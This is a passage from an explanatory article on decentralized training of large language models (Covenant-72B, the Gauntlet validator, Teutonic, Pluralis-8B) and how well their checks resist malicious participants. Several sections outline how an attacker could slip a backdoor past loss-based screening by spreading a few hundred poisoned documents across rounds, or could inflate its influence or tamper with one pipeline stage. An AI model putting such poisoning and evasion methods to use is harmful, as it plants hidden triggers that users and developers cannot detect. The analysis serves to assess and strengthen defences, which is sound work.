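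Covenant-72B is seven times as large as INTELLECT-1, but its clients needed only 70 seconds to communicate after each period of training, compared with 8.3 minutes for INTELLECT-1. INTELLECT-1's clients trained for about 38 minutes at a time, so they spent about 82% of their time training.

The exact amount of training is uncertain because clients sent only pseudo-gradients and were free to improve their own software. Covenant AI estimated the number of tokens from the number of clients and the expected batch size, according to its progress report *Checkpoint-One*.

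### What the loss test could miss

The benchmark results show that the system worked despite whatever faults and attempts to cheat occurred, but nobody knows whether a skilled attacker took part, so they don't show how well it would resist one. The Covenant-72B report describes no controlled attack. The 2025 simulations of the rating system compared a normal client with one that trained on twice as much data and one that had fallen three rounds behind. The ratings quickly separated the three clients, but none was malicious.

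A backdoor is the clearest concern. The loss test uses ordinary text, which would rarely contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues point out that standard evaluations can miss a backdoor for the same reason. An attacker could train properly on its assigned data, add a few poisoned examples, and submit a pseudo-gradient that still improves the model.

An attack could require very few poisoned examples. Each client trained on 5,760 sequences per round. If 250 poisoned documents were enough, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a client could spread them over 100 rounds at two or three per round. They would make up about 0.04% of its data, which would probably have no measurable effect on its score. The attack might still fail, because averaging weakens each client's contribution and compression could remove such a faint signal. But a Byzantine client doesn't have to train normally,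 so it could strengthen the signal until its score began to drop.

The rating system could even help a well-funded attacker. Clients that process more data tend to earn better ratings, so an attacker with more GPUs than the others could include some poison and still rank near the top.

After the run, the team fine-tuned the model on another 14.8 billion tokens to produce a chat version. The fine-tuning may have weakened any backdoor without necessarily removing it. A fairly simple test would be to run Gauntlet on a small model, let one client plant a known backdoor, and measure how often the trigger works at the end.

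### Why this would not work for private data

Covenant-72B resembles federated learning in its algorithm, but Gauntlet depends on conditions that a federation of hospitals or banks would not have.

Most importantly, the training data are public. The validator knows which text it assigned to each client and can calculate the loss on it. It couldn't do this with patient records that never leave a hospital. The server could still test updates on public medical text, but doing so, like outlier removal, might penalize an honest hospital with unusual patients.

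Gauntlet also relies on all clients having similar data. With similar data, scaling every submission to a similar length seems safe, and a client that reduces the loss less than the others probably did less work. If clients had different tasks, one that trained well on translation might still barely reduce the loss on medical notes.

Privacy would be a further obstacle. Covenant-72B's clients could read each other's submissions, which is harmless when the data are public. A private federation would probably need secure aggregation, which would prevent it from testing submissions one at a time.

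Participants needed no approval to join the run, but the cost of the hardware excluded most organisations too. To be competitive, a client needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre GPUs.

Clients had to trust the validator, though not each other. Bittensor has several validators, which put their own tokens at risk and jointly determine the rewards. In the 2025 run, however, the validator with the most tokens at stake supplied the list of selected clients and the model checkpoints for newcomers. Covenant AI reports that the same kind of arrangement caused trouble in the larger run because the validator sometimes ran out of memory, which could leave clients out of sync with the shared model. A dishonest validator could do more damage than a faulty one, for instance by selecting only clients that it controlled.

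### What happened to the network

Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, a month after publishing its results. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control over the network and suspending payments to Covenant AI's projects, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves was also one of the researchers behind Gauntlet.

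The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied being able to suspend payments. He said he had only sold some of his tokens, as any holder could. He did not respond to the broader claim about who controls the network. Whoever is right, the dispute was about a kind of trust that Gauntlet doesn't address, because screening clients can't protect a run from the people who control its funding or rules. Some people connected to the project later moved to another network, according to OpenAgents' *OAPN #3*.

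Steeves replaced the training system with a contest called Teutonic, which began on 13 April. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* reports that the goal is a model with one trillion parameters. Each participant now trains the current best model in any way they like and submits the whole model, rather than sending an update to be averaged with others. If the new model has a clearly lower loss on a shared sample of text, it replaces the old one, and its owner collects all the rewards until another model replaces it.

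A 70-day contest from June to August 2026 produced dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which has 8.6 billion parameters despite its name. Of 2,163 challenges, 203 succeeded. The model averaged 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B, which is more than eight times as large.

This is weak evidence about which system trains models more efficiently, because participants could use any data. The model's documentation doesn't name the datasets or mention whether anyone checked them for benchmark questions. The contest is also less secure than Covenant-72B, where a malicious client had to influence the model through an average with about 16 others. In Teutonic, a single winner controls every parameter until the next successful challenge. The main test is again the loss on ordinary text, so a winner could add a backdoor while slightly improving the model. Later winners start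 from that model, so their models might inherit the backdoor, though their training could also weaken it.

Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) found in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that an earlier winner-takes-all contest on Bittensor encouraged participants to hoard their models instead of sharing progress. Teutonic's next model is supposed to have about 110 billion parameters, but the starting version greyAll described in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* still had random weights.

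### Later runs and unreliable machines

Other large projects in 2026 have focused on machines that fail or disappear. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) tests training across eight groups of machines that can continue when others fail. One simulation assumed 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, or one failure about every 26 seconds across the system. In tests with a 5-billion-parameter model, the method kept more of the hardware doing useful work than ordinary synchronized training, and the resulting models were about equally good. But crashes are much easier to handle than plausible but harmful updates.

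The closest successor to Covenant-72B is Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). It was trained on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, and the 330 machines that contributed were mostly consumer GPUs. Consumer GPUs could contribute because no machine had to hold the whole model. The system divides the model's layers into seven stages, and each machine works on one of them. Text passes through the stages in order, and machines working on the same stage average some of their parameters every 20 steps.

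Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. A newcomer with an outdated copy of the model first receives averages for 400 steps without contributing to them, then prepares its optimizer for another 100 steps. A machine that fails two of its last three averaging rounds shuts itself down. In smaller tests, training got worse once fewer than about 85% of machines completed the averaging, and recovered after the failing machines were removed.

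The operator kept control of the most sensitive parts by computing the averages only on its own machines and barring contributors from the first and last stages. A gatekeeper also checked each newcomer's software before admitting it. These measures prevent many faults and make some attacks harder, but the averaging itself is not robust, because it weights each machine by the number of examples the machine reports having processed. As in the original version of federated averaging, a dishonest participant could gain influence by exaggerating that number, though here it would also have to get past the software check.

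Splitting the model also allows attacks that robust aggregation can't stop. A malicious machine can pass false intermediate results to the next stage. *SENTINEL* (2026) explains that existing robust aggregation rules don't apply to these results, because the rules compare parameter gradients from several copies of the model. SENTINEL instead uses trusted machines to check the results that pass between stages. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes how an attacker who controls only one middle stage could try to make a model answer unsafe prompts. The attacker first trains a backdoored copy separately, then gradually adds the backdoor to its own stage during the shared training.

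In decentralized reinforcement learning, clients may share the model's answers instead of updates. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) tested attacks in which some clients shared malicious answers for the others to learn from. One defence checked how likely the model was to produce each answer, and another used a language model as a judge. They stopped up to 100% of these attacks, but failed against clients that sent extremely long answers to waste the others' time, because an honest answer can also be long. Gauntlet still lacks a controlled test of this kind.
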